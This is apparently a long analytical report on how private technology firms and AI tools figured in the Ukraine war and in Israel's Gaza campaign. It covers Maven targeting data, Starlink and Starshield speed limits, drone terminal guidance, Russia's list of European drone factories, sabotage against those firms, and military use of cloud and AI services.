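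These numbers measure what the Americans sent but don't show how many of the locations Ukraine struck or how many it would have found anyway. An April 2024 New York Times report, summarised in the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, described the difficulty of getting "21st-century data into 19th-century trenches".

The officers did not call the locations targets. They called them "points of interest", because they worried that "targets" would provoke Russia or imply that the United States was fighting. Each package, Kraus writes, often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The New York Times describes the information as precise, so the deliberate vagueness may have been small, or the officers may have dropped it later. In Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview,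 Manson says the wording was meant to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. The decision to strike belonged to Ukraine. (Whether passing such data can make a state a party to the war is a legal question, which the choice of a noun is unlikely to settle.)

The division of labour meant something because a Ukrainian commander could refuse to fire, but in practice it could mean very little. Manson told Fresh Air of cases in which the Ukrainians' information showed what looked like an ordinary truck, while the Americans could see that it was a mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians to trust them and hit it. The commander then approves the strike without being able to check the reason for it. In another case, Ukraine hit a target 18 minutes after the Americans had identified it. The Americans disagreed among themselves about how far to go. General Chris Donahue, who had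 commanded the corps, later agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system.

The Biden administration also restricted where American personnel could work and which areas they could help Ukraine strike, but it kept relaxing these rules. It let about a dozen military advisers, called "subject matter experts", into Kyiv, then raised the number to about three dozen, and eventually let them travel to command posts nearer the fighting. In January 2024 officers in Wiesbaden jointly planned a campaign against about 100 Russian military targets across Crimea. That spring, to protect Kharkiv, the administration drew an "ops box", a zone inside Russia where the Americans could supply precise coordinates, and later enlarged it. The CIA needed special exemptions to help with targets on Russian soil, and it obtained them for specific objectives. The New York Times connects this arrangement to the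 September 2024 drone attack on a huge munitions depot at Toropets, 290 miles north of the Ukrainian border.

Many of the most provocative steps were secret, and rules that Moscow didn't know about could not reassure it. The rules may still have restrained the Americans, and moving in small steps let the administration see how Russia reacted to each one before taking the next. Russia never attacked a NATO state over these steps, which suggests that its threshold was higher than officials had feared in 2022, though nobody could have known this beforehand.

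Palantir, which built Maven, is also in a different position from SpaceX. American soldiers used the platform on classified networks, and their government decided what to pass on. Manson writes that Anthropic, whose model Claude later ran inside Maven, cannot know every use of its tool in classified operations. The state therefore has almost all the discretion here, because vendors can hardly refuse uses they cannot see.

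Some of the state's own checks may now run on vendor software too. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes a disclosure tool that tracks the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners, processes requests and automatically distributes material cleared for release. Its policy library runs on a large language model. CSIS does not say whether the tool has been used for Ukraine. If it were, the slow official review that once limited how much intelligence went to Kyiv would be much faster, and a mistake in the rules could send out many locations before an officer noticed.

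### The suspension of March 2025

In early March 2025, days after Trump and Zelenskyy quarrelled publicly in the Oval Office, the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing. On 6 March Ukrainian forces lost access to American-supplied Maxar satellite images, a Ukrainian military source told Seyler (2025) of ABC News. Maxar is an American company, but the loss of access did not by itself show that the company had cut Ukraine off.

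Ukraine lost access to commercial satellite images on Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, a portal that offers more than 55 partner nations images the US government has already bought. Maxar hosts the portal, but the government decided to suspend Ukraine's access. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the programme, said it had acted under the administration's directive. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) adds that Ukraine could still buy images directly from the companies, and that Maxar reported no change to its other customers' programmes.

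Washington also had a stronger power, "shutter control", which lets it restrict what American satellite companies photograph or sell. Industry sources told Breaking Defense that the government had never used this power to block sales abroad and had not stopped the companies from photographing Ukraine.

The roles of company and state are easiest to tell apart in this episode. An agency announced the decision, named the authority behind it and described its scope, and the company confirmed the same facts. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* reports that access began to return on 12 March, a day after talks between the two governments. Even so, Maxar sent the emails telling Ukrainian users that their accounts worked again.

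The suspension lasted less than a week, too short to show how well Ukraine could fight without the images. Its political effect was probably larger. Moscow had just seen Washington stop sharing intelligence within days and resume after a negotiation, and could reasonably conclude that any intelligence supplied afterwards had the president's consent.

### Speed limits for both armies

SpaceX never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but by 2024 Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that intermediaries had imported through third countries and registered to front men. At the end of 2025 the troops began fitting the terminals to strike drones that could reach 80 kilometres behind the front, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A Starlink link is hard to jam and lets the pilot steer the drone in real time. *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction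 Campaign* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) connects the terminals to a surge of attacks on Ukrainian supply routes in January 2026.

Kyiv and SpaceX had put up with the smuggled terminals for two years, apparently because a general block would have hurt Ukraine more than Russia. Ukrainian units had far more unregistered terminals than the Russians did. According to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026), Fedorov, then digital minister, said in 2024 that losing Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for drone operations.

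According to The Insider, the solution came in two steps. By 31 January 2026 the network was blocking any terminal in Ukraine that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour. Few ground vehicles near the front go that fast, so the limit mostly affected drones, Russian or Ukrainian. On 2 February Fedorov announced a whitelist, under which only registered terminals would work. Soldiers registered theirs through Delta, and civilians through public service centres. The speed limit was a quick measure, but the whitelist made it possible to cut off Russian users while Ukrainian ones stayed connected.

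On 5 February Russian troops reported mass Starlink outages. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* quotes Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that Russian units had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many areas. Beskrestnov had good reason to exaggerate, but the Institute for the Study of War also judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian logistics, and Russian soldiers were publicly asking for donations to buy replacement equipment.

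In a post quoted by TechSpot, Musk wrote that "the steps we took" had worked, while Fedorov presented the whitelist as Ukraine's work with SpaceX. Neither said Washington had ordered it. From Russia's perspective, a private American company had just helped Ukraine's army by disabling Russian forces' communications, which went well beyond selling a general service.

Eight months later, in October 2026, a similar limit applied to Ukraine. Crews found that Starshield, SpaceX's more heavily encrypted military service, stopped working on drones flying faster than 160 kilometres an hour. Cook (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their earlier speed. Ukraine uses Starshield to steer interceptors into Russia's jet-powered attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to 125 miles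 behind the front.

The accounts of who imposed the limit conflict:

- Musk accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". He denied responsibility for limits on Starshield and said its use was up to the US government.
- SpaceX told Ukraine that there were no restrictions and blamed a technical issue, according to Zelenskyy, who said he did not believe it.
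- The activist Serhii Sternenko suspected that SpaceX had acted at the Trump administration's request, according to Katola (2026), in *New Starlink restrictions disrupt Ukrainian drone missions*.
- Reuters sources said that the order came from inside the White House, as Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, report. A senior US official told the agency that Trump himself had not requested it, according to a summary by Davis (2026).

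The Reuters account is the most convincing. The American official's denial does not contradict its main claim, because an order can come from the White House without the president asking for it. The account also fits Musk's statement that the government controls Starshield. A technical fault is harder to believe, because faults do not usually produce a round-number speed limit that lasts for weeks. Still, the sources are anonymous, and the order is not public.

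It is also unclear whether the limit was continuous. SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026), published on 12 November, implies that the limit had eased and then returned, but two Ukrainian soldiers told Newsweek a few days later that the October limits were still in place.

### Intelligence for long-range strikes in late 2026

American help with Ukraine's deep strikes continued after the Biden administration. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence had for months helped Ukraine attack Russian energy sites, including with the route, altitude and timing of drone raids. This help overlaps with what the HUR's PRISMA software does. *'Everybody loves a winner'* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in August 2026 that intelligence sharing had returned to full strength while Ukraine's medium- and long-range strikes were hitting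 Russia's oil industry hard.

By November the administration's public position was very different. Trump demanded that Ukraine stop hitting refineries and diesel infrastructure, blaming the attacks for a global shortage. On 17 November Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told Ukraine's backers at NATO headquarters that deep strikes had not helped end the war and had probably made the Kremlin more willing to escalate. He wanted support to go to the front line and to "midrange strikes". He declined to comment on Starshield, then said that the United States was "taking steps that are consistent with that policy" (Cook, 2026, *US urges Ukraine backers to prioritize front-line gear*, Associated Press).

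Colby spoke about the focus of support and did not say that the United States had stopped supplying intelligence for raids deep inside Russia. The sharing that Livingstone described in August may have continued, or Washington may have quietly narrowed it. The Starshield limit is not good evidence of a cutoff, because it fits Colby's policy badly. It slows interceptors, which are defensive, and strikes within 125 miles of the front, which are roughly the kind he said he wanted to support. Either the officials who set the limit chose a crude measure, or they had a purpose that Colby did not describe.

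### Russia's warning and the Viasat attack

In September 2022 and again on 26 October, Konstantin Vorontsov, an arms-control official in Russia's foreign ministry, told the United Nations that commercial satellites might become targets. In October he said that "quasi-civil infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliation strike", as translated by the Russian state agency TASS. The Moscow Times (2022) explained that this statement covered the kind of services that Starlink, Maxar and Planet Labs were providing to Ukraine.

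Unlike the Sputnik commentators who later discussed Palantir, Vorontsov was speaking for the Russian government. He complained about the use of commercial satellites "by the United States and its allies", which treats the companies as tools of a state. But he said only that such satellites "may" be targets. *Russia says private satellites could become 'legitimate target' during wartime* (2022) quotes him as calling their use "indirect involvement in military conflicts". That wording does not call the United States a participant, so it did not commit Moscow to respond.

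Russia's best-known attack on a commercial satellite network came months before the warning. About an hour before the invasion on 24 February 2022, attackers entered the management network of KA-SAT, Viasat's satellite broadband service. According to Viasat, they got in through a badly configured remote-access device and sent commands to large numbers of home and office modems at once. The attack left the satellite undamaged, but the commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

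The attack disabled modems for several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. About 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote connection but kept generating electricity automatically. Britain said the main target was probably the Ukrainian military.

The attack affected NATO countries on the first day of the war but did not draw them into it. It killed nobody, and the United States, Britain and the European Union did not publicly blame Russia until 10 May, when most of the disruption had ended. If a missile had cut off the same customers by destroying a ground station in Germany, NATO countries would have found it far harder to treat the attack as minor.

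The threats continued after SpaceX disconnected Russian users in 2026. The television host Vladimir Solovyov suggested attacking the satellites, or the factories that make Starlink terminals, according to The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. SpaceX makes terminals in Texas, so an attack on the factory there would be an attack on the United States. The War Zone treats the remark as Solovyov's usual bluster, which seems right.

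### Restraint by the company and blame for the state

A company may keep its service out of the most dangerous operations when its government will not. The main evidence is Crimea in 2022, but Musk's decision there rested on his own guess about Russian nuclear policy, and Ukraine hit the fleet soon afterwards with the CIA's help. The same discretion allowed SpaceX to disable Russian communications in 2026, which helped Ukraine and gave Russia a new grievance. There is also little reason to expect a company's caution to last. Bienvenue and colleagues cite analysts who worry that firms with essential wartime technology may change their loyalties if they can earn more elsewhere.

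The less hopeful reading is that a government that can shut off a vendor's service will be blamed for what is done with it. This has become more plausible since 2022, when an American official could say, with some truth, that Starlink was Musk's business. The Pentagon has paid for Starlink service in Ukraine since June 2023, and if the Reuters account is right, the White House can now slow Ukrainian drones across the whole front. If a Starshield-guided drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour destroyed a Russian depot, a Russian planner could fairly ask why Washington had set the speed limit at 160.

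But Russia has not attacked the United States over Starlink or Palantir, despite blaming it, so the evidence supports the second reading more as a prediction of Russia's statements than of its actions.

Restricting supply also has drawbacks. After the November disruptions, Zelenskyy told the US government and SpaceX that it was "important to be on the right side of history". If Washington did order the limit to signal restraint to Moscow, this was an odd way to do it, because Washington would not acknowledge the order and SpaceX was telling Ukraine that no restriction existed.

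## Drone autonomy software and Russia's list of European factories

Russian jamming can cut a Ukrainian pilot's live link to a drone, and since October 2026 the speed limit on Starshield can too. Terminal guidance, the onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch, makes losing the link matter less. Foreign companies sell such software to Ukraine, and some now also help build whole drones for the country in Germany. In April 2026 Russia's defence ministry published the names and addresses of 21 companies it accused of making drones or drone parts for Ukraine, and a senior Russian official called them potential targets.

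### How terminal guidance works

The pilot flies the drone towards the target by live video. When the target comes into view, the pilot marks it on the screen, and the software stores what that part of the picture looks like. The software then searches each new video frame for the best match, starting near the target's position in the previous frame. If the match drifts to the left of the frame, the drone turns left to stay on a collision course. The pilot can watch and call off the attack as long as the link to the drone holds, but if it fails, the drone keeps following the match until it hits something.

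Drones' radio links tend to fail close to the target, partly because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a truck carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. The jammer is 100 times closer, so its signal at the drone is 10,000 times stronger. Directional antennas and relay drones reduce this disadvantage. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. Some crews replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, but the cable adds weight and can snag.

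The software therefore only has to work for a short time. The Hornet can lock on from up to 500 metres away, a distance that a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. Kateryna Bondar of the American think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that this kind of guidance raises the share of attacks that hit from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. That estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and crews may save guided drones for clear targets in the open, which would make the software look better than it is.

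With a weapon that selects its own targets, a person supplies an area and a general description, such as "military trucks", and the software chooses which truck to hit. With terminal guidance, a person has already chosen the truck. That difference can disappear if the marked truck drives behind some trees and a similar one comes out. The software may follow the second truck, and with the link down nobody can correct it. The drone would then hit a vehicle that no human had chosen, although its makers never designed it to select targets.

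Jamming creates demand for this software on both sides, and Russia has drones with similar functions, some of which run on American chips. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses the drone war as an example of competitive pressure, because both armies rapidly expanded their production and use of drones despite international talks on governing such weapons. Ukrainian commanders have little reason to wait for those talks while their drones keep losing their links.

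### Auterion, Helsing and production in Germany

Auterion, a German-American start-up, sells a small computer with guidance software that fits many types of drone. In July 2025 it said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 of these kits by the end of the year, under a Pentagon contract worth almost $50 million. Helsing, based in Munich, sells complete drones as well as software. It announced 4,000 of its HF-1 strike drones for Ukraine and then, in February 2025, another 6,000 of a newer model, the HX-2. Two months later Bloomberg reported complaints that the HF-1 was expensive and its software unreliable.

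These numbers come from company announcements and do not show how many drones reached the front or hit anything. The figure of 10,000 Hornets is a better sign of importance because it describes use, although it too comes from the Ukrainian side.

Auterion's role grew in April 2026, when it announced a contract for "thousands of mid-range, heavy AI-guided autonomous strike systems" on the day that President Zelenskyy and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, held consultations in Berlin. Auterion will build the systems in Germany with the Ukrainian drone maker Airlogix, according to Rosenthal's opinion article *Russia marks German-Ukrainian drone factories as ‘potential targets’* (2026). The two leaders viewed the venture's Anubis and Seth-X drones at the chancellery. The company calls the drones mid-range, but their reported range is 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow and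 well beyond.

"AI-guided" is also a loose term for a drone like this. It could mean software that tracks a target in the last kilometre, or software that navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, which helps when Russia jams satellite navigation. A drone that flies to the coordinates of a refinery does not need software to choose between targets such as trucks.

*Long-range drones for Ukraine*, an article on a website critical of German foreign policy, describes production lines under construction at a plant near Munich and plans for a second factory at an undisclosed place in eastern Germany. It also covers Quantum Systems, a German drone maker whose joint venture with Ukraine's Frontline Robotics aims to build up to 10,000 Linza drones a year. A main reason for producing them in Germany is that Russia can bomb factories in Ukraine. Quantum Systems also has a contract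 for 15,000 Strila interceptors, according to a Handelsblatt report that Rosenthal cites. These shoot down Russian drones, so they are much harder to present as a threat to Russia.

After the Berlin meeting, the German defence ministry also announced that it would help to finance what it called "deep strike capabilities". Germany is therefore the supplier state for the Airlogix drones, and it both hosts the factory and provides part of the funding. A company that assembles drones is easier for Russia to locate than one that sells only software, which can be written almost anywhere.

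### The list of 15 April 2026

The day after the Berlin meeting, Russia's defence ministry published the addresses in two lists. The first, "Branches of Ukrainian Companies in Europe", had 11 entries, and the second, "Foreign Enterprises Producing Components", had 10, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry publishes list of European drone manufacturers*. The entries cover twelve countries:

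- Britain, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the Czech Republic in the first list.
- Germany and the Czech Republic again in the second, with Spain, Italy, Turkey and Israel.

The ministry said that in late March several European governments had decided to make and supply more drones for strikes on Russian territory. Doval reports in *Potential targets*, for Euronews, that the ministry called the decision a deliberate step towards escalation that was turning these countries into Ukraine's "strategic rear", and warned of "unpredictable consequences". It also said that Europeans should know the addresses of these companies as well as the "true causes" of threats to their security.

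The ministry did not call the sites targets, but Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, did so the same day. He wrote in an English post on X that Europeans must take the statement literally, as "a list of potential targets for the Russian armed forces", and that the timing of any attack would depend on later events. SOFX's *Russia’s Target List of European Drone Firms Includes a Munich Residential Address* (2026) reproduces the post.

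Medvedev holds a high office, so his threat counts for more than a retired colonel's remarks on Sputnik. But he does not command the armed forces, and he has threatened Western countries many times during the war. Steinmann noted soon afterwards, in *Russia exposes European drone sites as Moscow escalates Ukraine-linked pressure campaign*, that Russia had not formally designated any of the sites as military targets. The Russian government could therefore frighten the companies with Medvedev's words and still deny that it had threatened to attack a NATO country.

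Some of the addresses did not reliably identify a factory. A Meduza reader noticed that one in Munich, Lerchenauer Strasse 28, was a residential building, and SOFX confirmed this with public maps. Yemets and Pohorilov report in *Potential targets* that the public broadcaster LRT found more than 700 companies registered on the listed street in Vilnius, none of them apparently linked to the military firms that Russia had named. The ministry may have copied some entries from company registers, where a business can give a flat or a shared office as its address. A missile aimed at such an address could kill people nearby without damaging the production line.

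### Which listed companies make autonomy software

Very few of the 21 companies are known for autonomy software. bne IntelliNews' *Russia publishes European address of Ukrainian drone-makers* (2026) names most of the first group, which consists largely of long-range drone makers. Firepoint in Britain makes the FP-1 and FP-2 strike drones. Antonov, the Ukrainian aircraft manufacturer, which is listed with a site in Poland, makes the An-196 Liutyi.

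Three entries have a closer connection to AI:

- Airlogix, which bne IntelliNews lists as "Airlogistics Germany", builds the Anubis with Auterion. Auterion supplies the software but is not on the list.
- Terminal Autonomy, with an address in Riga, makes the AQ-400 Scythe, an inexpensive long-range drone. It also built the airframe of Helsing's HF-1, so in that case too a listed company made the drone and an unlisted one the software.
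- Destinus, in the Dutch town of Hengelo, makes the Ruta. In 2025 it agreed to buy Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-vision software for aircraft.

The component makers are further removed from target selection. DefenseMirror's *Russia Threatens to Target European Companies Supplying Drone Components to Ukraine* (2026) identifies Elsight in Israel as a supplier of cellular connectivity modules, Tualcom in Turkey as a supplier of satellite-navigation receivers, and DowAksa, also in Turkey, as a supplier of carbon fibre. PBS, in the Czech Republic, makes small jet engines. The Madrid company listed as "Navigation UAV" is probably UAV Navigation, which makes autopilots. An autopilot is a form of autonomy because it keeps a drone stable and on its route, but it does not recognise targets.

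The list also omits Helsing, one of Europe's best-known makers of military AI. If Russia had wanted to punish companies for supplying AI, it would hardly have left out both Helsing and Auterion while including a carbon-fibre plant. The ministry's stated complaint was about drones that reach Russian territory, which would apply equally to a long-range drone without AI.

### Warnings and added security

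On 3 March, about six weeks before the list appeared, the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, and the federal criminal police wrote to defence companies about Russian spying and sabotage. BfV's *Sensibilisierung zu Ausspäh- und Sabotageversuchen durch russische Nachrichtendienste* (2026), the text of that letter, warns that news of Russian operations can by itself intimidate managers and disrupt business with Ukraine. On 14 April, the day before the list appeared, Euronews (2026) reported further warnings and said that start-ups entering the defence business were considered especially likely targets for spies.

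In July the BfV issued a longer notice to industry, *Sicherheits- und Verteidigungsbranche als Zielfläche* (2026). The BfV interprets the list's publication primarily as a reaction to closer German-Ukrainian cooperation, but rates the danger to companies working with Ukraine as still high. It also describes a case that looks much more like preparation than the list does. Prosecutors accuse a man and a woman of spying for Russian intelligence on someone whose company sends drones and drone parts from Germany to Ukraine. The man allegedly searched for information online and filmed the target's workplace. After he moved to Spain, the woman allegedly took over and filmed the target's registered home address. The BfV suspects that they were preparing further operations against this person.

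Much of the BfV's advice is about revealing less. It suggests that companies reconsider publishing site plans and describe jobs in general terms, and that staff avoid naming their workplaces and projects on career websites. It also advises employees to report damaged fences and drones overhead. These measures would make sabotage harder, but a company that announces its contracts and shows its drones at the chancellery can hardly go unnoticed.

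The BfV wrote the notice for the whole defence industry and also covered left-wing extremists, attacks on an Israeli company and the trade in phone location data. The Russian government newspaper, Российская газета, reported it the next day under the headline *Контрразведка Германии опубликовала инструкцию для компаний ВПК* (2026), which presents the advice as instructions for the companies on Russia's list. The article shows how difficult it is to warn companies about intimidation without adding to it, as the BfV's letter had suggested in March.

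The threat also became an issue in German politics. In late July the far-right AfD, which opposes arming Ukraine, asked the government in parliament whether it had contacted or protected the listed companies. Keuter, Otten and colleagues (2026), in *Sicherheitslage Deutschlands vor dem Hintergrund ukrainischer Drohnenangriffe*, also asked whether weapons used against Russia contained German parts or software. These are reasonable questions for an opposition to ask, but they show how a threat from Moscow can make it politically harder to supply Ukraine even if Russia never fires a missile.

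By October, Germany's main industry association was complaining that intelligence warnings took too long to lead to protection, according to *Germany stays in Russia's sabotage crosshairs* (Zoria, 2026).

### Fires and plots at drone companies

From August 2026, a series of attacks and plots hit companies that supply Ukraine:

- On 15 August, arsonists set fire to a building in Tallinn used by Milrem Robotics, an Estonian maker of military robots. Latvia later detained three of its citizens. Estonian authorities were investigating possible Russian involvement, according to The Moscow Times' *В Европе пытались подорвать четвертый за месяц военный завод* (2026).
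- Later that month, Slovak police announced that they had prevented an arson attack on a drone factory near Prešov, which the news site Denník N identified as belonging to the Ukrainian company Skyeton. Police seized a mixture of petrol and polystyrene that they called napalm. Investigators say someone hired the three suspects, and about 70 employees could have been inside, as Zoria (2026), in *A gasoline and polystyrene mix*, reports.
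- On 31 August, a fire broke out at a WB Electronics plant in Skarżysko-Kamienna, Poland. A camera had recorded someone coming in through the fence, according to Doluda (2026), in *Fire breaks out at Polish manufacturer supplying drones to Ukraine*. Two days later the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said there was no doubt that the fire was deliberate, NV's *Tusk* (2026) reports.
- In early September, German authorities were investigating an arson attack on a defence company in Munich and suspected Russian intelligence, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Germany suspects Russian intelligence behind arson attack*.
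- On 14 September, a fire broke out beside the Carfil arms plant in Brașov, Romania. Romanian intelligence and prosecutors later tied it to a network coordinated by Russia, with two suspects held in Germany and one in Poland, according to Großwald's *Romania ties the Carfil fire in Brașov to Russian sabotage* (2026).
- In October, Poland was investigating a plot to burn down a site of Flytronic, another company in the WB group. Someone had tried to recruit the arsonist through Telegram, Anwer (2026), in *Poland probes plot to torch drone factory supplying Ukraine*, reports.

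The Moscow Times also lists an explosion on 13 August at a KNDS ammunition factory near Rome. Ammunition factories can explode by accident, so without evidence of sabotage, the explosion is weak evidence of Russian involvement.

The evidence of Russian direction is strongest in Romania, where state agencies have named a coordinated network, though Carfil is not known to make drones. According to *Russia is targeting heads of defence companies* (Olech, 2026), Polish prosecutors believe that someone planted an incendiary charge at WB and are investigating possible involvement with a foreign intelligence service. The investigation alone does not prove such involvement. In Slovakia, the public evidence shows only that someone paid the suspects.

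This uncertainty comes partly from how the attacks are carried out, since police can catch an attacker who does not know who hired him. The BfV describes "low-level agents", untrained people whom Russian services recruit over messaging apps for single jobs and fairly small payments. 24 Канал's *Росія запустила кампанію з диверсій на заводах з виробництва зброї у Європі* (2026) cites Western intelligence for a similar account, in which the Kremlin uses local criminals and tries to stay below the threshold for NATO's collective-defence clause, Article 5.

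Skyeton's experience suggests how much NATO's border affects Russia's choice of methods. A Russian attack had destroyed the company's Kyiv office in May 2026. If Russia was also behind the Slovak plot, it used open military force against the company in Ukraine but hired arsonists to target it on NATO territory.

Executives are also in danger. Germany has foiled a plot to murder Armin Papperger, the head of the arms company Rheinmetall, and Olech writes that the head of Finland's Patria now appears in public with protection. *Once considered “taboo,” Russian assassination plots against European defense executives are escalating* (Murdoch, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that European spy agencies are seeing more such plots, meant to scare companies out of supplying Ukraine.

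Milrem, Skyeton, WB, Carfil and Flytronic are not among the reported names on Russia's list. The Munich fire may have hit one of the two listed companies with addresses in the city, but no attack on a listed site had been confirmed by early December 2026. The attackers also do not seem to have chosen targets for their AI work. The WB plant that burned makes pumps for drones, which suggests that the attackers cared about supplies to Ukraine in general or picked a building that was easy to enter.

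### Intimidation or preparation

The list makes most sense as intimidation. An army planning a surprise attack would not normally warn its targets, and it would want the address of the factory rather than a block of flats. The ministry published the list the day after a major German-Ukrainian agreement and addressed it to the European public. It most likely wanted investors, employees and neighbours to object to the next joint venture. Intimidation would also be much cheaper than an attack, and could work even if only a few small companies withdrew.

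The case for preparation rests partly on later statements by Russian officials. In June Russia's ambassador to Belgium, Denis Gonchar, said the list might grow, according to Life.ru's *Список с адресами производств БПЛА для ВСУ в Европе может быть расширен* (2026). Later that month Andrei Kolesnik, a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee, predicted strikes on the factories, according to BlackSeaNews' *В Госдуме РФ заявили о будущих ударах по заводам дронов в Европе*. In October Yulia Zhdanova, who heads a Russian delegation at arms-control talks, said the sites remained a focus of Russia's attention, РИА Новости's *Жданова* (2026) reports. If Russia ever attacked a factory, it could cite these statements as fair warning, and it would want to argue that the host country had chosen to become part of Ukraine's rear.

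There are also precedents for attacks outside the main war zone. *Long-range drones for Ukraine* argues that Ukraine broke a taboo by attacking tankers in the Mediterranean and that Russia might now strike companies in third countries. DefenseMirror suggested that Iran's attacks on American companies and facilities in the Gulf inspired the list. Neither precedent fits Germany well. A strike on a German factory would hit NATO territory, unlike the attacks on tankers at sea, and Iran was already at war with the United States when it attacked American companies.

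On this evidence, a missile strike on a European drone factory looks unlikely, and the wrong addresses make the list a poor guide for planning one. Sabotage has already happened, but the saboteurs do not seem to have worked from the list. A company missing from the 21 names in April had little reason to feel safe, as Skyeton and WB found out in August.

The list could still become more dangerous even if its wording stays the same, because the ministry has published the addresses and the reason that someone would need to recruit an arsonist over Telegram. The case that the list is preparation for attacks would be much stronger if an attack on one of the 21 companies were confirmed, or if a corrected list replaced the registered offices with the actual plants.

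## Cloud and AI services in Gaza: Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the Israeli military

Israel developed its best-known AI targeting systems itself, but its military used them alongside storage, computing power, translation and general-purpose AI models from American companies. A cloud company's services may be several steps removed from a strike, so its role in any one attack is much harder to establish than the role of a company whose software steers a drone.

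The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. By February 2025, health ministries in Gaza and Lebanon had counted more than 50,000 dead.

### Lavender and Gospel

Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Officers reportedly set the score above which they can mark a person as a target. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

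The tool he described starts with people the military already suspects and looks for features they share in surveillance data. It then searches the rest of the population for the same features. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200 until 2024, suggests possible features, such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant or changing phones repeatedly.

War makes a change of address or phone a less reliable clue, because people who flee their homes change both. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million adults, it would mark 10,000 civilians.

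In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. One of his sources normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, according to an excerpt in Longreads (2024). *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the Israeli military's reply that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". That reply doesn't settle how officers used Lavender, because they could treat a database of suspects as a list of targets if they barely checked the entries.

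Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites as targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts that the military created to build a "bank" of targets before a war. The directorate draws on drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance, and reportedly uses Gospel to turn this material into targets faster than analysts could. According to The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post that an analyst vets each proposal before it enters the bank. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), says in a statement on the two tools that the claims of autonomous target selection come from unidentified sources.

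Human Rights Watch argues that these tools may increase the danger to civilians. It could not document when and where the Israeli military used them, or how much other intelligence its officers consulted. The military says AI has made its targeting more accurate and often reduced civilian casualties.

### What the American companies supplied

Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the Israeli military's top information technology officer, said in a 2024 presentation that the war effort had strained the military's own servers and made it more dependent on outside companies. With the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services on a screen behind her, she said AI had brought "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

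*Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes the presentation and gives figures from internal company data. In March 2024 the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI tools was nearly 200 times higher than shortly before the Hamas attack. The data the military kept on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. The increase in AI use may partly reflect a low starting point, and the figure does not separate targeting from office work.

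The Israeli military heavily used transcription and translation tools, and it bought OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military. That may be accurate, but the military could still use OpenAI's models as a Microsoft customer.

### How a phone call could become intelligence for a strike

The published accounts suggest five steps:

1. Unit 8200 intercepts calls and stores the recordings on Azure. Leaked documents support this, and Microsoft later confirmed parts of the story.
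2. Software transcribes the calls and translates them from Arabic to Hebrew. Company data shows heavy use of such tools, and an Israeli intelligence officer described the process to the Associated Press.
3. An analyst searches the text. The officer said Azure could find people giving each other directions, for example.
4. The analyst compares the results with Israel's own targeting systems to work out a location. This comes from the same officer.
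5. Planners use the intelligence for an air strike. Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that they had seen the archive used this way or knew of it.

The evidence for storage and language processing is strong because it includes company records. The evidence for the later steps depends on anonymous insiders, who had access but whose accounts outsiders cannot check. Nobody has publicly connected a particular recording on Azure to a particular strike. The insiders' claim could mean that a call revealed where someone was, or only that it added background on a person the military had already decided to attack.

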